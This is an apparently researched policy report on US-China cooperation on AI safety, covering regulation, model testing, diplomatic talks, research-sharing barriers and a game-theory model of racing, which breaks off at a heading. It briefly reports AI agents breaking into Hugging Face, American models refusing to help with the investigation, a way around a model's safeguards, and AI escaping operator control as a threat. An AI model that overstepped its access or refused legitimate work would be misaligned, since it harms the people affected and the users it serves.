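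*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more optimistic. It lists four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. This overstates the agreement, because Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese recognition of AI persuasion as a danger, and by the commentary's own account people still debate the last item.

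Even on cyberattacks and weapons, the two governments agree mainly on the danger from terrorists and criminals. After the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would seek ways to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Each government also suspects the other of misusing AI, and a meeting could not easily adopt a rule against such misuse without accusing one of its hosts.

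### What each government requires of its own developers

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 TC260 standard quoted by Wasil and Durgin, a company should suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy information" three times in a row or five times in a day.

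Sheehan and Singer say that China's binding AI rules so far have mainly been meant to control political content. China's rules on companion chatbots took effect in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Beijing relies mostly on guidance to address catastrophic risks, and its 2025 framework is not binding. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that year mentioned AI but imposed no new duties, and new AI emergency response guidelines referred only briefly to the risks of frontier models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not hurried to write more binding law and exerts its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

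Chinese guidance can become binding quickly, though. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260's standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of the first framework. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year included the safety of AI agents and companion services but had no separate item on weapons. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars want a general AI law that covers extreme risks, but Concordia AI says it is unclear whether the government will pass one.

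Optimists sometimes read too much into official Chinese documents. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. It infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. But planners can list AI to make sure some agency has to respond, without expecting a disaster soon. In May 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander cited Matt Sheehan for the view that China was taking AI risks more seriously. His evidence was a technical committee's updated guidance, which included a realistic assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models. This public admission is fairly credible because rivals could use it against China. But MacCarthy and Schonander don't name the guidance, so it is hard to judge how far the admission went.

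The US federal government requires less of developers before they release a model than China does. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before releasing it. According to the GCSP commentary, the scheme concentrates on cybersecurity and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. Some states require more. California makes developers report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control and the theft of a model's parameters. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report such incidents.

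| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Companies must file algorithms and security assessments for services that could sway public opinion | Companies may give the government up to 30 days' access |
| Political content | Binding controls | No comparable federal rule |
| Weapons and loss of control | Mostly guidance and standards | Voluntary federal tests, mainly for cyber risks |
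| Serious incidents | Frameworks call for rapid reporting | Mandatory reports under some state laws |

The two countries roughly agree on which models deserve extra attention. According to the commentary, TC260 has a separate tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ calculations, close to the threshold in a bipartisan American bill. Biden's order used the same figure.

### Safety tests of Chinese and American models

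CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark covers more risks than CAICT has published results on. The second version, published in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. During 2025, CAICT had published results only on false answers and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI says the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. CAICT does not name the companies it tests.

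The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's. Clark's remark is good evidence that some Chinese scientists look for the same dangers and can find them. But DeepSeek and Moonshot do not have to pass a test just because a state-backed laboratory publishes it.

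American evaluators report that Chinese models have weak safeguards. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The center found serious security weaknesses in the models and close agreement with Communist Party positions. Neither the Commerce Department nor the CNAS writer summarising the reports, who wants Washington to "go on offense" against Chinese AI developers, is a neutral judge. But the center's findings agree with an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, which found the model worse than American ones at refusing bioweapons requests.

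American companies have also published more about their own tests. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described testing for dangerous capabilities. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, tested how capable and well aligned its models were but did not report tests for dangerous capabilities. The documents date from 2024 or earlier, so they show only the early practices of Chinese companies.

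A developer may fear AI's dangers and still release a model with weak safeguards. It may have less money for testing, or may reason that users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards anyway. Refusing more requests is also not always safer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, American models declined to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The breach happened even though OpenAI is one of the companies that test most thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

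In August, the developer of that model, Z.ai, announced a successor, GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at hacking as the leading American models, but delayed publishing the new model's parameters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay was more costly than publishing a test, and Z.ai could hardly afford to lose users for the sake of appearances, since a Bloomberg analyst considered its finances "completely unsustainable". Z.ai admitted, however, that it could not control how people changed the model once the parameters were public, so the precaution was limited.

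In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its tests of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the summaries in its *AI Safety in China*.

### What happened in Geneva

Americans who doubt China's motives often cite the Geneva talks of May 2024. McGuire believes the Chinese side cared more about catching up than about shared dangers. In May 2026 he still described China's willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments as "low", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

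People who favour talks agree with part of his account. Singer also says the Chinese came to get export controls lifted, and China-US Focus reports the same aim. But Singer concludes that the American technical experts and Chinese diplomats had expected different conversations. He thinks a better conversation is now possible because China has since invested more in AI safety.

China sent more than diplomats to its talks on AI with the United States. The official American summary, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024), lists officials from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and its internet regulator, as well as the foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs office. Several of these bodies regulate or fund AI. The list does not show how much the officials knew about AI, and an industry ministry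 can send a good negotiator who has never tested a model. According to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which made him a specialist in the United States rather than in AI.

According to China's own summary, which Geopolitechs published in English, the two sides presented their views on AI risks and on measures to govern them, so the Chinese delegation did discuss risks, at least in general terms. It stressed that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. Both governments called the talks constructive. But the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Since both delegations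 complained about the other side, the complaints don't show that only one of them lacked interest in shared dangers.

Neither government had expected much from the Geneva talks. The day before, Capelouto (2024), in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, reported that officials and experts did not foresee any pledges. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes a meeting of mid-level officials that was not aimed at substantive outcomes. The talks are poor evidence of what China would have accepted, because the Americans do not seem to have come with an agreement to offer.

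Later events in 2024 also count somewhat against McGuire. After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited China, both governments indicated that a second round of talks was likely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, but it did not take place before Biden left office. The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons did follow in November, even though Washington had not lifted its chip controls. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. McGuire could reply that Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing to it, since China had no evident wish to let AI launch its nuclear missiles.

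The public record does not settle the argument, because the talks were private and each government chose what to put in its summary. McGuire is probably right that export controls were a Chinese priority in Geneva, since both critics and supporters of talks say so. But the summaries are not enough to support his further claim that Beijing had little interest in shared dangers.

### Telling sincerity from bargaining

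Statements made just before a summit are weak evidence of what a government fears, because one that only wanted chips could also praise human control and propose a dialogue. China's minister of state security published his essay on the dangers of AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and TC260 issued a third version of its framework in time for the same visit. Both documents might be sincere, but a good negotiator would also have released them before the visit.

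Private conversations can be just as ambiguous. Before the Beijing summit, a writer for Townhall met Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power and about trade blacklists, and only afterwards asked to talk about "managed risk" instead of competition. McGuire would expect that order, but an official who badly wanted chips and also feared runaway AI might use the same order, because chips were the more immediate problem.

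Actions that involve some sacrifice at home are better evidence of what China fears, especially when few Americans are watching. TC260 released its 2025 framework during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. For that and other reasons, Sheehan and Singer judge that its drafters were writing mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, although they also published an English translation. Z.ai's delay is stronger evidence because the company could lose users as a result, but it shows only one developer's fears, not the government's.

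The most convincing sign that China fears the same dangers as the United States would be a Chinese regulator stopping a profitable model because it could help build a weapon or might escape control. Neither the framework nor the binding rules on content and companion chatbots requires that. Further evidence would be CAICT publishing bad results for loss of control and naming the companies. If Beijing kept working on the incident channel while chip controls stayed in force, that would suggest it wanted more than chips, though it might also keep talking for years in the hope of getting them.

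Chinese officials could apply the same test to Washington. The federal government leaves pre-release testing voluntary. It showed that it would impose costs on an American developer when it kept Anthropic's most capable models off the market for weeks in 2026. But it did so through export controls, and an official in Beijing could easily have concluded that Washington was more worried about China getting the models than about the models themselves.

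## What American and Chinese researchers can share, and what keeps them apart

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, developers trained models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models less harmful, and the same training made the models more useful to customers. American and Chinese scientists who work together on safety could therefore improve each other's models or learn each other's secrets. Laws and blacklists in both countries also keep these scientists apart, often regardless of what they want to study.

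### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways joint research could hurt a country that takes part. It could advance the most capable AI systems, including abilities neither government wants to spread. It could help a rival catch up, which worries the leading country most. It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers estimating what an AI attack would do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

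Rivals have accepted such risks before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and both countries gained if neither had an accident. Sheehan makes much the same argument for giving Chinese testers a good safety technique and asking for nothing back.

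Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of AI safety research against these risks.

| Research area | Pushes the frontier forward | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows a partner to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
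| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, are best suited to cooperation. Examples include a definition of an AI incident or a rule about when a developer should delay a release. Experts who draft a protocol mostly write down what both sides already know, so nobody has to reveal a new technique. The risk is that governments and companies will shape the standard to benefit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese companies that benefited from standards the companies had pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but consider such cases exceptional.

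Verification methods confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The parties can agree beforehand what a method will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory with cameras of a fixed resolution, so each knew what the others could see. But a method that relies on special features in chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and a partner who helps write the software could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the risk of planted flaws. Joint development also has an advantage, because each government is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped build.

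Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Sharing a testing program such as Inspect, which the British government's AI institute published, reveals little. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to train ordinary models, although the other users might notice.

Evaluations test what a model can do, but a good tester has to get the best possible performance out of the model, and the methods for doing so can also improve it in everyday use. Researchers found years ago that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it.

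These ratings are judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh them against the benefits, though a subject can be safe to share because it is unimportant. Two of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues with Chinese scientists, so they had some reason to find subjects to discuss, and none of the group works at a Chinese institution. Security officials in either country might well give worse ratings. The analysis also dates from April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do to other people's software. But the order of the four areas seems sound, because it depends on how much each project requires the partners to reveal, and that has not changed. Bengio and colleagues cite the paper in their 2026 Singapore report to support the case for shared safety research.

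### A report format and a weapons test

Suppose the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and CAICT, the Chinese state think tank that tests models, agree on a common format for reporting safety tests. Each report would give the model's name and version, the danger tested, whether the safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get around them, and the result. Each country would test its own models with its own secret questions.

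The format would be useful because CAICT's 2024 tests checked for refusals, while American policy under Biden focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A separate line for each would show readers in both countries what a test had measured. Agreeing on the form would reveal very little. The completed reports would be more sensitive, because terrorists could use a bad result to choose which open-weight model to download. The testers could limit that risk by reporting results in broad bands or by sending the worst ones only to the other government, but neither precaution would stop a government from filing a false report.

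If the same two bodies tested one model together to find out what it knows about biological weapons, they would first need questions from people who understand which steps in making a pathogen are difficult. The list of questions would itself be a guide to those steps. They would have to switch off the model's safeguards, because a refusal does not show what the model knows. They would use their best methods for drawing out answers, and each side would learn the other's. Someone would then have to check the answers, and the correct ones would be a target for theft. Bengio and colleagues report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could be misused.

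The weapons test therefore carries all four risks, and the format does little to reduce them. Researchers have built early versions of secure computing environments that might help in part, by letting a tester run private questions on someone else's model. American testers could then question a Chinese model without its developer reading the questions. Checking the answers would still be difficult, because an expert who reads them learns what they contain. The two sides could also practise joint testing on something less dangerous, such as how often a model gives false information, and decide later whether they trusted the procedure enough for anything else.

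### A narrower science agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It came to cover about 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 further agreements, in fields from farming to nuclear safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December the State Department announced that the two countries had renewed it for five years.

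*US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies. The US government counts AI among those technologies. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* describes three changes that American negotiators also obtained. The agreement now applies only to work between the governments, whereas earlier versions also encouraged cooperation between universities. Neither government is to detain visiting scientists arbitrarily or stop them from leaving. The agreement also has an annex on sharing government data openly and on equal terms.

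None of this bars an American professor from writing a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua, though there is less official encouragement to do so. CSIS, a Washington think tank, said it was unclear whether the change would affect work with Chinese scientists at all. The exclusion matters more to officials. A lawyer could argue that research on keeping AI under control does not "develop" the technology, but a cautious agency would probably want a new legal basis before starting a joint programme. Some more modest exchanges on AI have continued. Students from Yale and Renmin University discussed AI governance in Beijing in March 2026, according to *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet ECNS.

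In June 2023 Representative Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers asked the State Department not to renew the agreement, VOA reports. They pointed to joint agricultural projects that used software for analysing drone images, which could also have military uses. The Congressional Research Service says that in 2017 American officials found more than 400 Chinese patents connected with projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. The patents support the complaint that China gained more than the United States did, but they do not prove theft, because a partner can legally patent the results of joint work.

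The critics also say that China has withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. A government that withholds virus samples could also withhold the logs of an escaped AI agent. CSIS answers that cooperation with China on influenza has been critical to improving the seasonal vaccine, and that a joint study over several decades helped prevent millions of birth defects. Both accounts can be true, since a partner may share freely for years and then stop when the results become embarrassing.

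### When an explanation counts as an export

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats the conversation as a "deemed export" to China, and the employer may need a licence. Universities have long relied on an exemption for "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish. The exemption rests on a Reagan administration directive that is still in force, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*.

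The exemption protects most academic work on AI safety, including work with Chinese nationals, but not a company's confidential tests of an unreleased model, which often contain the best evidence of dangerous behaviour. The exemption may also be shrinking. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, called for stronger protection of American research against misappropriation, and the Biden administration told agencies to collect more information from universities that receive federal money.

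On 12 June 2026, the US government used export rules to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States and abroad, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

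On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

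The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so. Officials had some reason to be nervous, because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards removed, and an earlier Mythos model had found flaws in every major operating system.

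The order applied to people from other countries as well as China. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost access just as a Chinese one did, and the letter's wording would also have barred any foreign staff of the British AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The order lasted only 18 days, but a government that agrees to test models with foreign scientists would now need to promise not to cut them off partway through.

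### Grants and blacklists

American universities depend heavily on federal grants, so a condition attached to the money can work much like a ban. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research, announced that it would bar scientists from using its grants to work with organisations on certain government blacklists, or with their employees. According to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), the leading researchers on a grant could not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept its support for their research. They and their universities would have to certify compliance when applying, and a false statement could bring legal penalties. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that NSF had previously approved such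 work case by case. NSF planned to start the ban during the fiscal year that began on 1 October.

SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes the journal Science as reporting that the ban would reach nearly all Chinese research institutions. That exaggerated the ban's reach in AI safety, at least in July. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not on the blacklists. Tsinghua alone employs many of the Chinese scientists who take part in AI safety dialogues.

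On 23 July the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list of foreign institutions engaged in "problematic activities", which now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The Pentagon said it wanted to stop unauthorised technology transfers. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was putting up "discriminatory barriers". NSF uses some of the Pentagon's blacklists, so its ban may now cover both universities.

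On the day of the Pentagon's announcement, *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reported that Fudan researchers were asking for clearly defined boundaries between security and development. Fudan's contacts with Americans continued after the listing. Two months later, Brookings published the recommendations on military AI by its own Melanie Sisson and Fudan's Tianjiao Jiang. A think tank can publish such joint work more easily than a university computer science department that needs NSF funding.

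In late May the White House budget office proposed a wider rule that could make the blacklists almost irrelevant. It would bar all federal grant money from research collaborations with "countries of concern", including China, according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*. The nearest precedent is the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has stopped scientists from using NASA's money for bilateral work with China. The proposal would in effect extend that amendment to every federal agency, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). A stopgap funding law delayed the rule from October, and as of August it was due to take effect in December. Congress was also discussing a ban on using federal research funds for work with certain Chinese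 organisations, according to *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026).

Nearly half a million people and organisations commented on the budget office's proposal. The Post analysed 50,000 of the comments and found that about 88 percent were negative. But the proposal would also give political appointees more power over grants of every kind, and many scientists may have objected to that rather than to the ban on work with China.

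The older blacklists give some idea of what the new rules would do. Several scholars at listed Chinese universities told Global Times that joint work with Americans had dwindled after the listing and had largely stopped. They spoke anonymously to a state newspaper, but their account is plausible. Pressure from Congress has also closed joint institutes without any new law. United Daily News reports that eight of the nine joint institutes that House investigators examined had closed by September 2025. One was the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, which linked two universities whose scientists helped start the international dialogues on AI safety.

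### Visas and the China Initiative

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. President Biden kept the order. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, according to CSIS. Chen reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years, although the visa rules are only one possible reason.

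Student exchange was already lopsided in 2023, when the United States had about 124,350 graduate students from China and a reported 469 Americans were studying in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics of cooperation see knowledge flowing from the United States to China. A supporter could argue instead that Washington should send more people to China to learn what its laboratories are doing.

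If the proposed international meeting were held in the United States, the American host could invite a scientist from a blacklisted university, and another part of the US government could refuse him entry. Holding the meeting in Singapore or Geneva would avoid that problem, and so would a written promise of visas for everyone on an agreed list.

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions rather than spying. It ended the programme in 2022. CSIS notes that the number of joint American-Chinese papers has fallen since 2018, while Chinese collaboration with the European Union has kept growing. This suggests that something specific to the United States discouraged joint work, but the initiative began just as relations between the two countries were deteriorating,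 so the two effects are hard to separate. CSIS also cites several studies indicating that investigations of scientists of Chinese origin reduced American scientific output overall. Researchers who remember those cases may turn down Chinese co-authors even where the law allows them to work together.

### What Beijing restricts

China also restricts data sharing. Its Data Security Law, in effect since September 2021, gives officials special control over "important data", which companies must submit for a government security assessment before sending it abroad. CSIS says working with data in China has become harder since then, and American negotiators sought the data annex to the science agreement partly for that reason.

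A revised law on state secrets followed in May 2024. It extends protection to "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. People whose jobs involve state secrets need approval to travel abroad. These categories are broad enough to make a cautious person say nothing. A tester at a state laboratory who found that a Chinese model could help make a nerve agent might have to ask permission before telling anyone abroad, and any official who granted it would be taking a personal risk.

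Some limits on travel are informal. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travelers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Many Chinese believe Washington did this in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief. Beijing published no such rule, so it is unclear whom the advice covered or whether it still applies. The advice has not stopped all prominent safety researchers from traveling, since Chinese scientists took part in the London dialogue in April 2026. Scientists at the frontier companies, who know the most about the newest models, may have less freedom to travel.

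### The dispute over NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important AI research conferences. In March 2026, its rules for that year's papers appeared to exclude authors from many organisations under American restrictions, including the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles at the conference. The China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, Caixin Global (2026) reported on 26 March.

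The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology announced a boycott. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

NeurIPS (2026) said its handbook had mistakenly linked to a government search tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and changed the link. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, confirms that the new link leads to a Treasury page of sanctioned people and companies. Reports that NeurIPS had shut out Huawei were accurate about the rule as first published, but the organisers withdrew it within days. The conference still cannot accept papers from anyone whom American sanctions law forbids it to deal with. The organisers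 say this was also true in earlier years and is normal for international conferences.

The apology did not end the boycott. In April The Wire China (2026) reported that the association would still not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists' work. This penalizes young researchers who need publications to win promotion. One Chinese academic told the outlet that deciding whether to submit had been "rather difficult", because his co-authors worked in different countries and companies. The conference opened in Sydney on 6 December, and its committee included a scientist from Peking University, so the break was not complete.

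The association's behaviour matters most to anyone planning a meeting on guardrails. It would be a natural partner for an American academy, yet it kept up a boycott after the organisers had corrected the error and apologised. An American host would be wise to have its lawyers review the invitation before sending it.

### Joint papers and the trend

Despite all this, American and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues also found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and still held that place in 2022, the last year for which they had complete data. But most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author, so Chinese researchers co-wrote far fewer of them than China's rank might suggest.

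Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of joint American-Chinese AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but rose by only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021. The pandemic probably explains part of the slowdown. In science as a whole, the number of joint papers began to fall after 2018.

These counts predate the blacklists and proposals of 2026, so they don't measure their effects. In July 2026, Peng said scientific collaboration was at a "historic low". Even a current count would miss some of the damage, because papers often appear a year or more after the work, and nobody can count the joint projects that scientists decided not to start.

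### What the barriers protect

The security case rests partly on proven theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Such information could help a competitor build the computing systems that frontier models depend on.

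Ding was an employee, however, so no rule on university grants would have stopped him. Companies guard against such theft by watching who copies their files. The grant rules address a slower loss, in which an American laboratory trains a visiting scientist or shares unpublished results, and a military institute in China later benefits. Because this can happen without anyone breaking the law, officials want to prevent the collaboration itself, and the size of the loss is hard to measure.

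The rules mostly judge a collaboration by who the partner is, while Bucknall and colleagues judge it by what the partners study. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Under NSF's ban, a grantee could not use its money to draft a definition of an AI incident with an engineer at a blacklisted university, although the definition would reveal almost nothing. The same grantee could publish a powerful new method for drawing dangerous answers out of a model, and the engineer could read it online. But a blacklist can take into account that a partner's employer also designs weapons, which a review of the subject alone would miss. A sensible policy would consider both, for example by allowing work on protocols with almost any institution and work on dangerous capabilities with hardly any.

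The two governments could agree on a common format for test reports without repealing any existing rules. The American grant rules limit what scientists do with federal money, not what officials discuss with their Chinese counterparts, and Beijing can authorise its own testers to take part. University scientists would be harder to include, though the budget office could help by exempting work that supports an official dialogue. A joint test for biological weapons knowledge would probably need an export licence for access to the American model, Chinese permission to disclose the results, and visas or travel approval for the testers. Even if the two presidents ordered all of this, their biologists would still have good reasons not to show each other the test questions.

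## Whether rivals can hold back, and how promises could be checked

Either country would give up almost nothing by adopting a common format for test reports, but it could lose customers, influence and perhaps security by slowing the development of a powerful model. Before agreeing to slow down, a government would want to know how likely its rival was to do the same, and how soon it would find out if the rival cheated.

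### A two-country example

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of accidents affects that choice. Two countries each decide whether to hold back on frontier AI or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead.

With these payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If its rival holds back, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma.

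Now suppose that racing by either country could cause an accident that harms both, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent and each country would lose 20 from it, each has an expected loss of 2, whether one or both of them race.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff without accidents | Payoff with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
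| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

If the rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, with 3 instead of 2. If the rival races, it should still race, because −1 is better than −2. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back:

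- Holding back earns 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average.
- Racing earns 2p − 1(1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average.

Holding back is better when 5p − 2 is greater than 3p − 1, or when p is greater than one half. More generally, if an accident does harm c, the threshold is 1/c. If c is 4, a country needs to be only 25 percent confident that its rival will hold back. If c is below 1, racing is better however trustworthy the rival is. A government that greatly fears an accident may therefore still race if it knows that its rival thinks accidents hardly matter.

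The example assumes that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer doubled the expected harm to 4, a country that joined the race would get 1 − 4 = −3, which is worse than the −2 it would get by staying out. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The example also gives each country only one decision, while a real government can start racing again once it catches its rival cheating. If quick detection cut the cheated country's loss from 2 to 1.5, a country would need to be only a third sure that its rival would hold back, instead of half sure. The example also treats the two countries as equals, doesn't let either slow down just a little, and ignores third countries and companies that might race against their own government's wishes.

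### What each side thinks the prize is

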